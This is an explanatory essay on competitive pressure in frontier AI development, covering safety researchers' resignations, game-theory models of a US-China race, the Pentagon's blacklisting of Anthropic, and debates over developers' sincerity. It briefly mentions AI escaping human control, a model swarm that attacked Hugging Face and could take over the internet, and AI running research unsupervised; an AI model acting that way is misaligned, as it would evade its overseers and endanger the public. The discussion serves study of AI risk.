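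Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose story MPR News ran as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The story noted that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, did reply in a personal capacity, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. He wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

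David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also objected to its practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" that get bigger as systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That could be true even if Robinson is right, because better safeguards may still fall behind more powerful models.

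After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson described himself as one of its longest-serving employees. If that's right, few people there can remember which exceptions the company once refused to make. But fast hiring also lowers average tenure, so this doesn't show that an unusual number of people with objections have left.

Other employees have misgivings but remain. Hubinger has stayed despite thinking the danger is enormous, and so have many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Kokotajlo, who still gives talks to staff at AI companies, told Mills that these employees continually ask themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". Coxon described his former colleagues as resigned to the race. In an interview with TIME, he said that many kept their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought everything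 might spiral out of control.

People can also change their views to fit a job instead of leaving it. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he used to believe what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. A company could end up with staff who object less either through this kind of adaptation or through selection, as people who object leave. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to survey the same employees over several years and compare the views of those who left with the views of those who stayed, both before and after the departures.

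### Should worried employees leave?

In an essay published on 8 October 2026, Bengio appeals to researchers at the frontier companies. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must get ahead of China, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to go first, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such systems safely. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time.

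Bengio also offers an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it lacks time and people. He is therefore recruiting as well as giving advice, although that doesn't make the advice wrong.

One argument for staying at an AI company is that if a careful tester leaves and a less careful one takes over, the model will be released just as soon but with worse tests. People inside can also influence decisions that outsiders only hear about later. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly in alignment tests, and somebody had to design those tests, run them and report the results.

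The effect of an employee's departure depends on their job. Someone like Coxon has scarce skills in making models more capable, so his departure may slow the company a little, while a safety researcher's departure removes a check. Bengio addresses his appeal to people who put safety first, many of whom work on those checks. His argument is strongest for researchers whose safety work mainly helps to get a model released, and weakest for those who can delay a release.

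The number of employees who leave also matters, because a company can replace one researcher but would struggle to replace half of a specialist team. Each employee may therefore be willing to leave if enough colleagues do, but see little point in leaving alone. Developers face the same problem with their competitors on a larger scale. A believable threat to resign can also give employees more influence while they stay, but they lose that influence if managers come to think they will never resign.

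Joe Benton took a middle course. He left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, the independent group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. At METR he can use what he learned inside a frontier company without depending on its share price, but he will see only the work that companies agree to show.

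## How does national defence add to the pressure?

When companies race, a government can slow all of them at once by passing a law, sending inspectors and taking offenders to court. A company that wants to be more careful then knows its competitors will have to be careful too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out in 2019 that countries would also need a competent regulator, but have no legitimate authority above them to put its rules into effect.

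The governments that could restrain AI companies are also their customers. They want the companies' best models for their own armed forces before a rival state has something better. Military competition between states can therefore make governments less willing to end the race between AI companies, which no other institution is able to end.

### Defence that looks like attack

States can end up competing even if none of them wants to attack, because one state's defensive preparations alarm its neighbours. This is known as the security dilemma. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 analysis, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the dilemma is worst when a state cannot tell its rival's defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Tanks, for example, can be used to invade as well as to defend, unlike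 fortresses.

Like a tank, AI can be used for both defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can repair them, can find the same flaws in a rival's software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that states already feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a conflict starts. A state that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, each side has more reason to break into the other's networks first.

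Losing may also be worse for a state than for a company. When a company fails, its staff find other jobs and its investors have other shares. A state that falls far behind could lose a war, and its leaders may accept a good deal of danger to avoid that.

### Weapons that act at machine speed

Bob Work, the US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, described how this pressure could arise with autonomous weapons. At a Washington Post forum while in office, he promised that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, according to The Cipher Brief's *From Robots to Satellites, the Pentagon Wants to Do Business*. He said it would delegate authority to machines only where events moved faster than people could react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he warned that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and said the Pentagon had not fully worked out how it would respond.

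Work also said, in a remark Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, that the United States would take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and left it "at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed".

Suppose a radar detects an attacking drone 500 metres away, flying at 50 metres a second. The defender has 10 seconds to stop it. If an officer needs 8 seconds to approve a shot and the gun needs 4 to aim and fire, the shot comes too late. The defender can fire in time by letting the gun shoot without approval. Once both sides do this, neither is faster than the other, and both have lost the time in which a person might notice a mistaken target, such as an ambulance.

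Both sides could sincerely make Work's promise and still end up with such weapons. Developing them takes years, so a careful defence ministry will start early in case its rival does. The rival can see the weapons programme but not the promise behind it.

Work's remarks show how a senior official reasoned, not what the Pentagon later did. His emphasis changed after he left office. In 2020 he told a conference that the Pentagon needed a top-down sense of urgency about AI, according to Breaking Defense's *We May Be Losing the Race for AI With China* (2020). He was speaking about military AI in general, not only about weapons that fire without approval.

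### RAND's model of two countries

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, reduce the rivalry to a single choice. Each of two countries develops AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. Four numbers determine the result:

- A is the value of AGI to the country that gets it first.
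- B is its value to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one, which is below 50%.
- c is the cost to each country, for instance from a war or an uncontrolled AI, if either one accelerates.

Two countries going at the same pace have equal chances of being first. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. If one country accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace, its chance of being first rises from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a small and a large value of c.

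| Shared cost | Both baseline | Accelerating against a baseline rival | Baseline against an accelerating rival | Both accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 60 | 84 − 10 = 74 | 36 − 10 = 26 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| c = 40 | 60 | 84 − 40 = 44 | 36 − 40 = −4 | 60 − 40 = 20 |

If c is below 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is above 24, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it.

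But however large c is, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, because in this model c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second accelerating country might in fact make a catastrophe more likely. Fear alone could then persuade a country to hold back, as it did for the two developers who each stood to lose 700.

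The model also assumes that both governments see the same danger. Suppose one believes c is 10 and the other believes it is 40. The first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, if it realises this, will accelerate as well, so one less worried government is enough to start a race.

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, while benefiting from the AI they already have. Each can now keep to the baseline pace and threaten to accelerate for good if the other does. If c is again 10 and both paces bring the same benefits along the way, a country that cheats loses 10 for certain, because the race it starts never stops. It gains its advantage of 24 only if AGI arrives before the other country responds. If the chance of AGI is 10% a round and the response takes one round, cheating gains 2.4 on average, less than the loss of 10, so restraint lasts.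 If the chance is 50%, the average gain is 12, which exceeds the loss, and restraint breaks down.

Secrecy has much the same effect as a short timeline. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country that could hide its acceleration for six rounds would have a 47% chance of AGI arriving before its rival reacted. Cheating would then gain about 11 and be worthwhile. An agreement therefore depends on how quickly each side can detect cheating, compared with how soon both expect AGI.

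Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is also easier to sustain when careful development earns more along the way and when coming first is worth little more than coming second. The first condition may be hard to meet. Companies make money by releasing better models sooner, so accelerating could easily earn them more in every round as well as at the end.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

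Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would carry three dangers: being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of superintelligence. Only the third is new, since earlier arms races also involved the first two.

A country that starts a race risks being overtaken, because at most one country can win. A country that stays out can be overtaken too, so this risk counts against racing only because racing could provoke a rival that was not trying to win. Rendall and colleagues think China may currently be such a rival.

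A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a state that feared losing its nuclear forces might let a machine decide when to launch them. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as the "dead hand". AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they would win. If one government thought its rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, it might attack before the rival's advantage became permanent.

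Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that last possibility. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a strike on data centres in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the two countries could already fight over. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a first strike would fail, but a government that wrongly feared one could still fire too soon in a crisis.

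When states race to develop AI, they leave less time for safety work, as competing companies do. This raises the risk of losing control of AI, which threatens the winner of the race as well as the loser. Rivalry between states also adds secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks and for scientists in the competing countries to share what they learn about safety.

### The case for racing

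The strongest argument for racing assumes that superintelligence will arrive whatever the United States does, and that whoever has it first will gain decisive power. An authoritarian government with that power could watch and coerce its people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove the government. If its system were also just as likely to escape control as an American one, American restraint would not prevent a catastrophe, and it would give up the chance of a better outcome if the system stayed under control.

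Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to work on alignment. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. On this view, the danger in a race comes from a narrow lead, so the United States should move faster now to build a lead large enough to let it slow down later.

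Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable but doubt several things Aschenbrenner's plan requires. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. The American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator in Washington.

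Epoch AI put the average gap between Chinese and American models at seven months. The United States could therefore delay for safety work by at most that long without falling behind, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. A faster American effort might not widen the gap if China copies the results or speeds up in response.

Even if the plan could work, racing has to reduce the danger of an authoritarian rival winning by more than it increases the danger of losing control. Suppose that without racing the United States has a 60% chance of being first, and there is a 10% chance that whoever is first loses control. Racing raises these figures to 80% and 20%. The chance that the rival ends up with a superintelligence it controls falls from 36% to 16%, a drop of 20 percentage points, while the chance of losing control rises by 10 points. With these invented numbers, racing is worthwhile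 only if the rival's victory would be more than half as bad as losing control.

If losing control means that everyone dies, that judgement is hard to defend, though some people do think permanent tyranny would be comparably bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials could come to think this way, as some did in the Cold War under the slogan "Better dead than Red". The argument for racing would be much stronger if the rival were careless and determined to continue, because racing might then add very little to the danger. The strength of that argument therefore depends heavily on what China is actually doing.

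### Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

The American government describes itself as racing. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". Under the strategy, a main condition of future purchases is that companies can deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law.

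In his strategy, Hegseth also tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The document does not define alignment, which may mean that AI systems behave as intended or merely that offices agree on a plan. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* he said the department now treated barriers in testing as operational risks. Some of those barriers may be pointless paperwork, but Hegseth ranks officials by speed, so they have little reason to look for the barriers that serve a purpose.

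In September, after the leaders of the AI companies had called for a slower pace, Donald Trump replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Open Magazine, *AI's Brake War*, 2026). He also said that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

Hegseth's strategy is mostly about giving three million military and civilian staff access to existing models, so it does not show that Washington is racing to superintelligence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the department's aim as a race to adopt AI, in which how widely people use the technology matters most. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. But the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions,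 which it would be unlikely to do if it cared only about reaching superintelligence first.

There is less evidence about China. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be focusing on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States focuses on the most advanced models. According to Open Magazine, China promotes cooperation on AI and rejects the idea that governing AI is a contest.

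Public statements are weak evidence of a government's plans, particularly when its country is behind and would benefit if the leading country slowed down. China's aims could also change. Rendall and colleagues cite an American news report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies could come close to superintelligence without any order from Beijing, since their models are only months behind the leading ones.

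On this evidence, the two countries compete for chips, customers and military advantage, but there is little sign that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. This matters for safety because a country can wait for a reliable model if it wants AI in every factory, but not if it believes the first superintelligence will decide everything.

### How the story of a race spreads

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people associated with the United States have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Opponents of regulation often warn that new rules would let China win. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical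 rivals".

Companies gain from presenting a rule that would cost them money as a threat to national security. Officials find this claim hard to check because the companies know more about the technology. Some executives probably believe it, but neither their sincerity nor their self-interest shows whether it is true.

The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can help make that rival more dangerous. The US Air Force gave some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and it was also the service that would receive new American missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The United States was in fact far ahead, and it kept building missiles after it found this out. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for this American advantage.

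Governments can also wrongly assume that a rival is holding back. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. A government that assumed without checking that China was not racing to develop AI could be badly wrong.

Expecting a race can cause one, because each side acts on what it expects the other to do. In RAND's model with c = 40, two countries both hold back if they expect restraint and both accelerate if they expect a race, even with no change in the technology. If Chinese leaders hear American officials say that the winner of AI wins everything, they have reason to prepare for the United States to act on that belief.

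AI companies cannot easily take back an argument once politicians believe it. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman were asking for more time, and Trump answered with the same argument that parts of their industry had used against regulation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also penalise a developer for keeping a restriction. The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In his January strategy, Hegseth had ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

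Negotiations failed, and in early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a company that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. In an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which the company's lawyers called a contradiction.

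The Pentagon could have let the contracts end in the ordinary way. Instead, as the legal blog Notice & Comment observed, it invoked a law the government has rarely used. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before its stock-market listing.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, while Judge Karen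 Henderson dissented.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's side. He contends that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. Many people who distrust the Pentagon would still rather have elected governments than AI companies decide how an army fights. The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

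Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is partly about safety, since it says AI is not yet reliable enough to control them. Its objection to surveillance is about rights and has little to do with a race. The dispute is also about who controls a model's use, not how fast developers build the next one. But the order behind the dispute came from a strategy centred on a race, and it applies to every company that wants to sell AI to the military. If Anthropic won't accept the terms, a competitor can, and any developer that shares its doubts now knows it may be excluded for refusing. Some staff at OpenAI and Google seem to have recognised this, and in March they filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

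Anthropic kept its two limits, so the pressure has not yet made it accept the risk. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. If the September ruling stands, a developer that insists on such limits could lose both its military contracts and its work for other defence contractors.

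## Do developers really reject these risks, or is competition an excuse?

Anthropic lost military business because it would not drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Accepting a loss like that is good evidence of what a company wants, but this dispute was about how existing models are used, not how fast new ones are built. Most of the evidence about speed is what people in the industry have said, and most of them lost little by saying it.

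### What leaders and employees have asked for

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, Dario Amodei thought it made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. In the September essay, he gives two reasons for now wanting to slow down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, as models increasingly help to build their successors. The second is his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

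Sam Altman responded to Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown by posting, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk's reply began "Dario is right" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). Demis Hassabis thought the details needed refining but called the direction correct (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). Altman also told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

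These preferences concern the pace of the whole group, as rejecting a risk on reflection requires, but they are vague. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, so a leader who wants a two-year delay and one who would tolerate two weeks could both agree with him. Such agreement may also mean little. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he registered xAI the same month. Either fear of being left behind or hypocrisy could explain this.

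The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ask only for the tools to slow AI down if necessary, but they also make the structural argument that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved. But most of the signers' colleagues did not sign, and a researcher who thinks the danger is small could still want the option to slow down as insurance.

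Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, although he considers the risk from current models low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, and core damage need not kill anyone. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

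Such estimates of extinction risk are personal judgements, since there are no past cases to base them on. Hubinger's estimate also covers AI from every developer, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic adds to the risk. And someone who thinks the risk is large may still find it acceptable.

### Four other explanations

Competition is one reason a developer might go ahead despite a danger like this. The table compares it with four others.

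| Why the developer goes ahead | Would it welcome a slowdown that binds everyone? | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Yes | More caution when rivals fall behind or must slow down too |
| It thinks the risk is low | No, unless the evidence changes | It slows down alone after an alarming result |
| It thinks the benefits justify the risk | A short one | It opposes a long halt even if everyone takes part |
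| It gains while others bear the harm | Only if its profits survive | It cuts corners even without rivals, and resists paying for damage |
| Its warnings are marketing, or a way to keep rivals out | Yes, if the rule hurts rivals more | Warnings that coincide with launches and fundraising |

A low estimate of the risk can't explain the conduct of people who publicly put it at 10% or 25%, but it may well explain the conduct of others. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, says that many people at OpenAI have not fully grasped what is at stake. Even at Anthropic, a low estimate may explain decisions about a particular model, because a developer can think its next model is safe and still fear the one it will build in three years. In its August safety report, the company judged the risk of catastrophe from AI that does its own research to be low, though with less confidence than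 before.

Leaders may also think the danger is large for the world but small for a company that works carefully. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling, and says he is deeply confident that humanity can prevail. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A leader who believes this and trusts their own company to do its job has a reason to keep developing AI.

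The benefits matter to Amodei personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. As a rough calculation, if advanced AI would prevent half of the 60 million or so deaths each year, delaying it by a year would lead to 30 million more deaths. With some 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths, so the delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Anyone who thinks an extra year would greatly reduce a 10% risk should therefore favor the delay. The benefits are a much better reason to oppose an indefinite halt, as Amodei does.

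Private gain is harder to rule out. If a catastrophe killed everyone, an executive's own death would be one of about eight billion, so almost all of the harm would fall on other people. David Krueger thinks most people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Ending the competition would not make a company that bears so little of the harm safe enough for everyone else. In the two-developer example, a company with no rivals chose to be careful because it would lose 400 in a catastrophe. If it would lose only 50, being careful would be worth 0.08 × 50 = 4 to it, and it would hurry whenever speed was worth more than that.

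Quartz allowed that the argument in Amodei's January essay might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude the day the essay appeared. This is weak evidence of marketing, since a company that updates its product constantly will have an update near almost any essay. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) makes the more serious charge that big American companies are warning about risk and helping to shape the rules just as cheap Chinese models threaten their business.

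Altman and Amodei, however, wrote about the dangers of AI before they co-founded their companies. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Coxon says executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private, which is the opposite of what they would do if the fears were marketing. The Council on Foreign Relations also noted that AI stocks fell in the week after the September statements. None of this shows that the companies' lobbying is disinterested. A chief executive can sincerely fear AI and also prefer the safety rule that burdens competitors most. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, even a purely selfish company may want common rules.

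### The case against Anthropic

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slower one, and that the company wants the government to require testing and auditing practices it already follows. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) concludes that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

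Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest listing ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. One structural defense is that a developer that refuses the money will have fewer chips than its rivals. But Altman had said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, so at least one competitor thought it could wait. OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as falling share prices. Even so, the comparison weakens any claim that competition left Anthropic no choice about the date.

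The day before the listing, a group led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI after warning that it could escape human control. They say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

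More than 1,000 people signed within a week, though they agree on little else. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signers include Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to advance faster. Another signer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. We therefore can't tell from the names whether Anthropic is too reckless or too fond of regulation. Some signers also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, hosts the downloadable models that compete with Claude. These interests don't make the signers wrong, any more than Amodei's shares make him wrong.

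The word "quietly" is unfair as a description of the most important change, since Anthropic announced in February that it was withdrawing its promise to pause and explained why. The charge about lobbying has more support. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and often praises the company, reviewed a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. He concedes a lot to the signers, but his view also suggests that damaging Anthropic alone could leave AI development to companies he likes less.

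The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticizes the disconnect between the company's safety branding and its conduct. Both a sincere company caught in a race and a cynical one would show that disconnect. Better evidence of sincerity would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that burdens it more than its rivals.

### How developers could take too much risk without knowing it

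Developers might also be taking too much risk by mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a group whose members all want to do good, and any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. The most optimistic member then decides for the whole group, and is likely to be mistaken.

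Suppose that building a system would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates this value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the system would do good. If nine developers judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁹, or about 79%. Someone will therefore probably build the system, even though a typical developer correctly judges it harmful.

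No one in this example is competing, and no one has knowingly accepted too much risk. The developer that went ahead sincerely expected good results. The problem is smaller for AI than in the example, because the leading companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not independent. But competition can make it worse, since the others have a reason to follow once the most optimistic developer goes ahead, and investors tend to fund optimists in the first place.

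Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person who could act alone should give weight to others' decisions to hold back. This advice helps little when nearly everyone is going ahead. It applies better to a decision such as whether to be the first to let an AI system run its own research without supervision, where hesitation by several well-informed rivals would be a useful warning.

Motivated reasoning is a different kind of mistake, the tendency to find good arguments for what one already wants to believe. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same evidence, and both lost money if they failed to agree. Knowing their side changed how students read the evidence. When they learned it before reading, 28% of pairs failed to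 settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards.

People at AI companies have a financial interest that may bias how they read the evidence about AI. Wishful thinking has plainly not persuaded Hubinger or Amodei that the danger is small, but it could affect other beliefs that matter just as much. An executive who fears AI can still be too confident that their own company is the most careful, that no rival would join a pause, or that China is racing to superintelligence. A test can show that a model is unsafe, but it is much harder to disprove the claim that a competitor would have done worse.

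A common rule would not correct either kind of mistake if the companies that wrote it were equally mistaken, but a second opinion from people who don't share their hopes might correct them.

### "If I don't, someone worse will"

In a May 2015 email, later disclosed in a lawsuit between the two men, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI opened that December. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build a more careful company, and Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI. Each new company was supposed to improve on the existing ones, but it also added to the competition they faced.

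The argument behind these decisions has five premises:

1. If we stay out, someone else will build the system at about the same time.
2. They will build it less safely than we would.
3. If we take part, we will displace them or make them more careful.
4. Our taking part won't add more danger than it removes.
5. We may do something dangerous if it makes the total danger smaller.

The first premise is easiest to defend over short periods. Anthropic has said that it had trained a version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but withheld it from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Over longer periods, the premise rests on what Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations calls a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented. But if a system arrives five years later, people may by then know how to control it.

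The second premise has the same weakness as Tan's "saviour premium", because every developer can believe it about itself. The third premise has some support, since other companies copied Anthropic's early safety policy.

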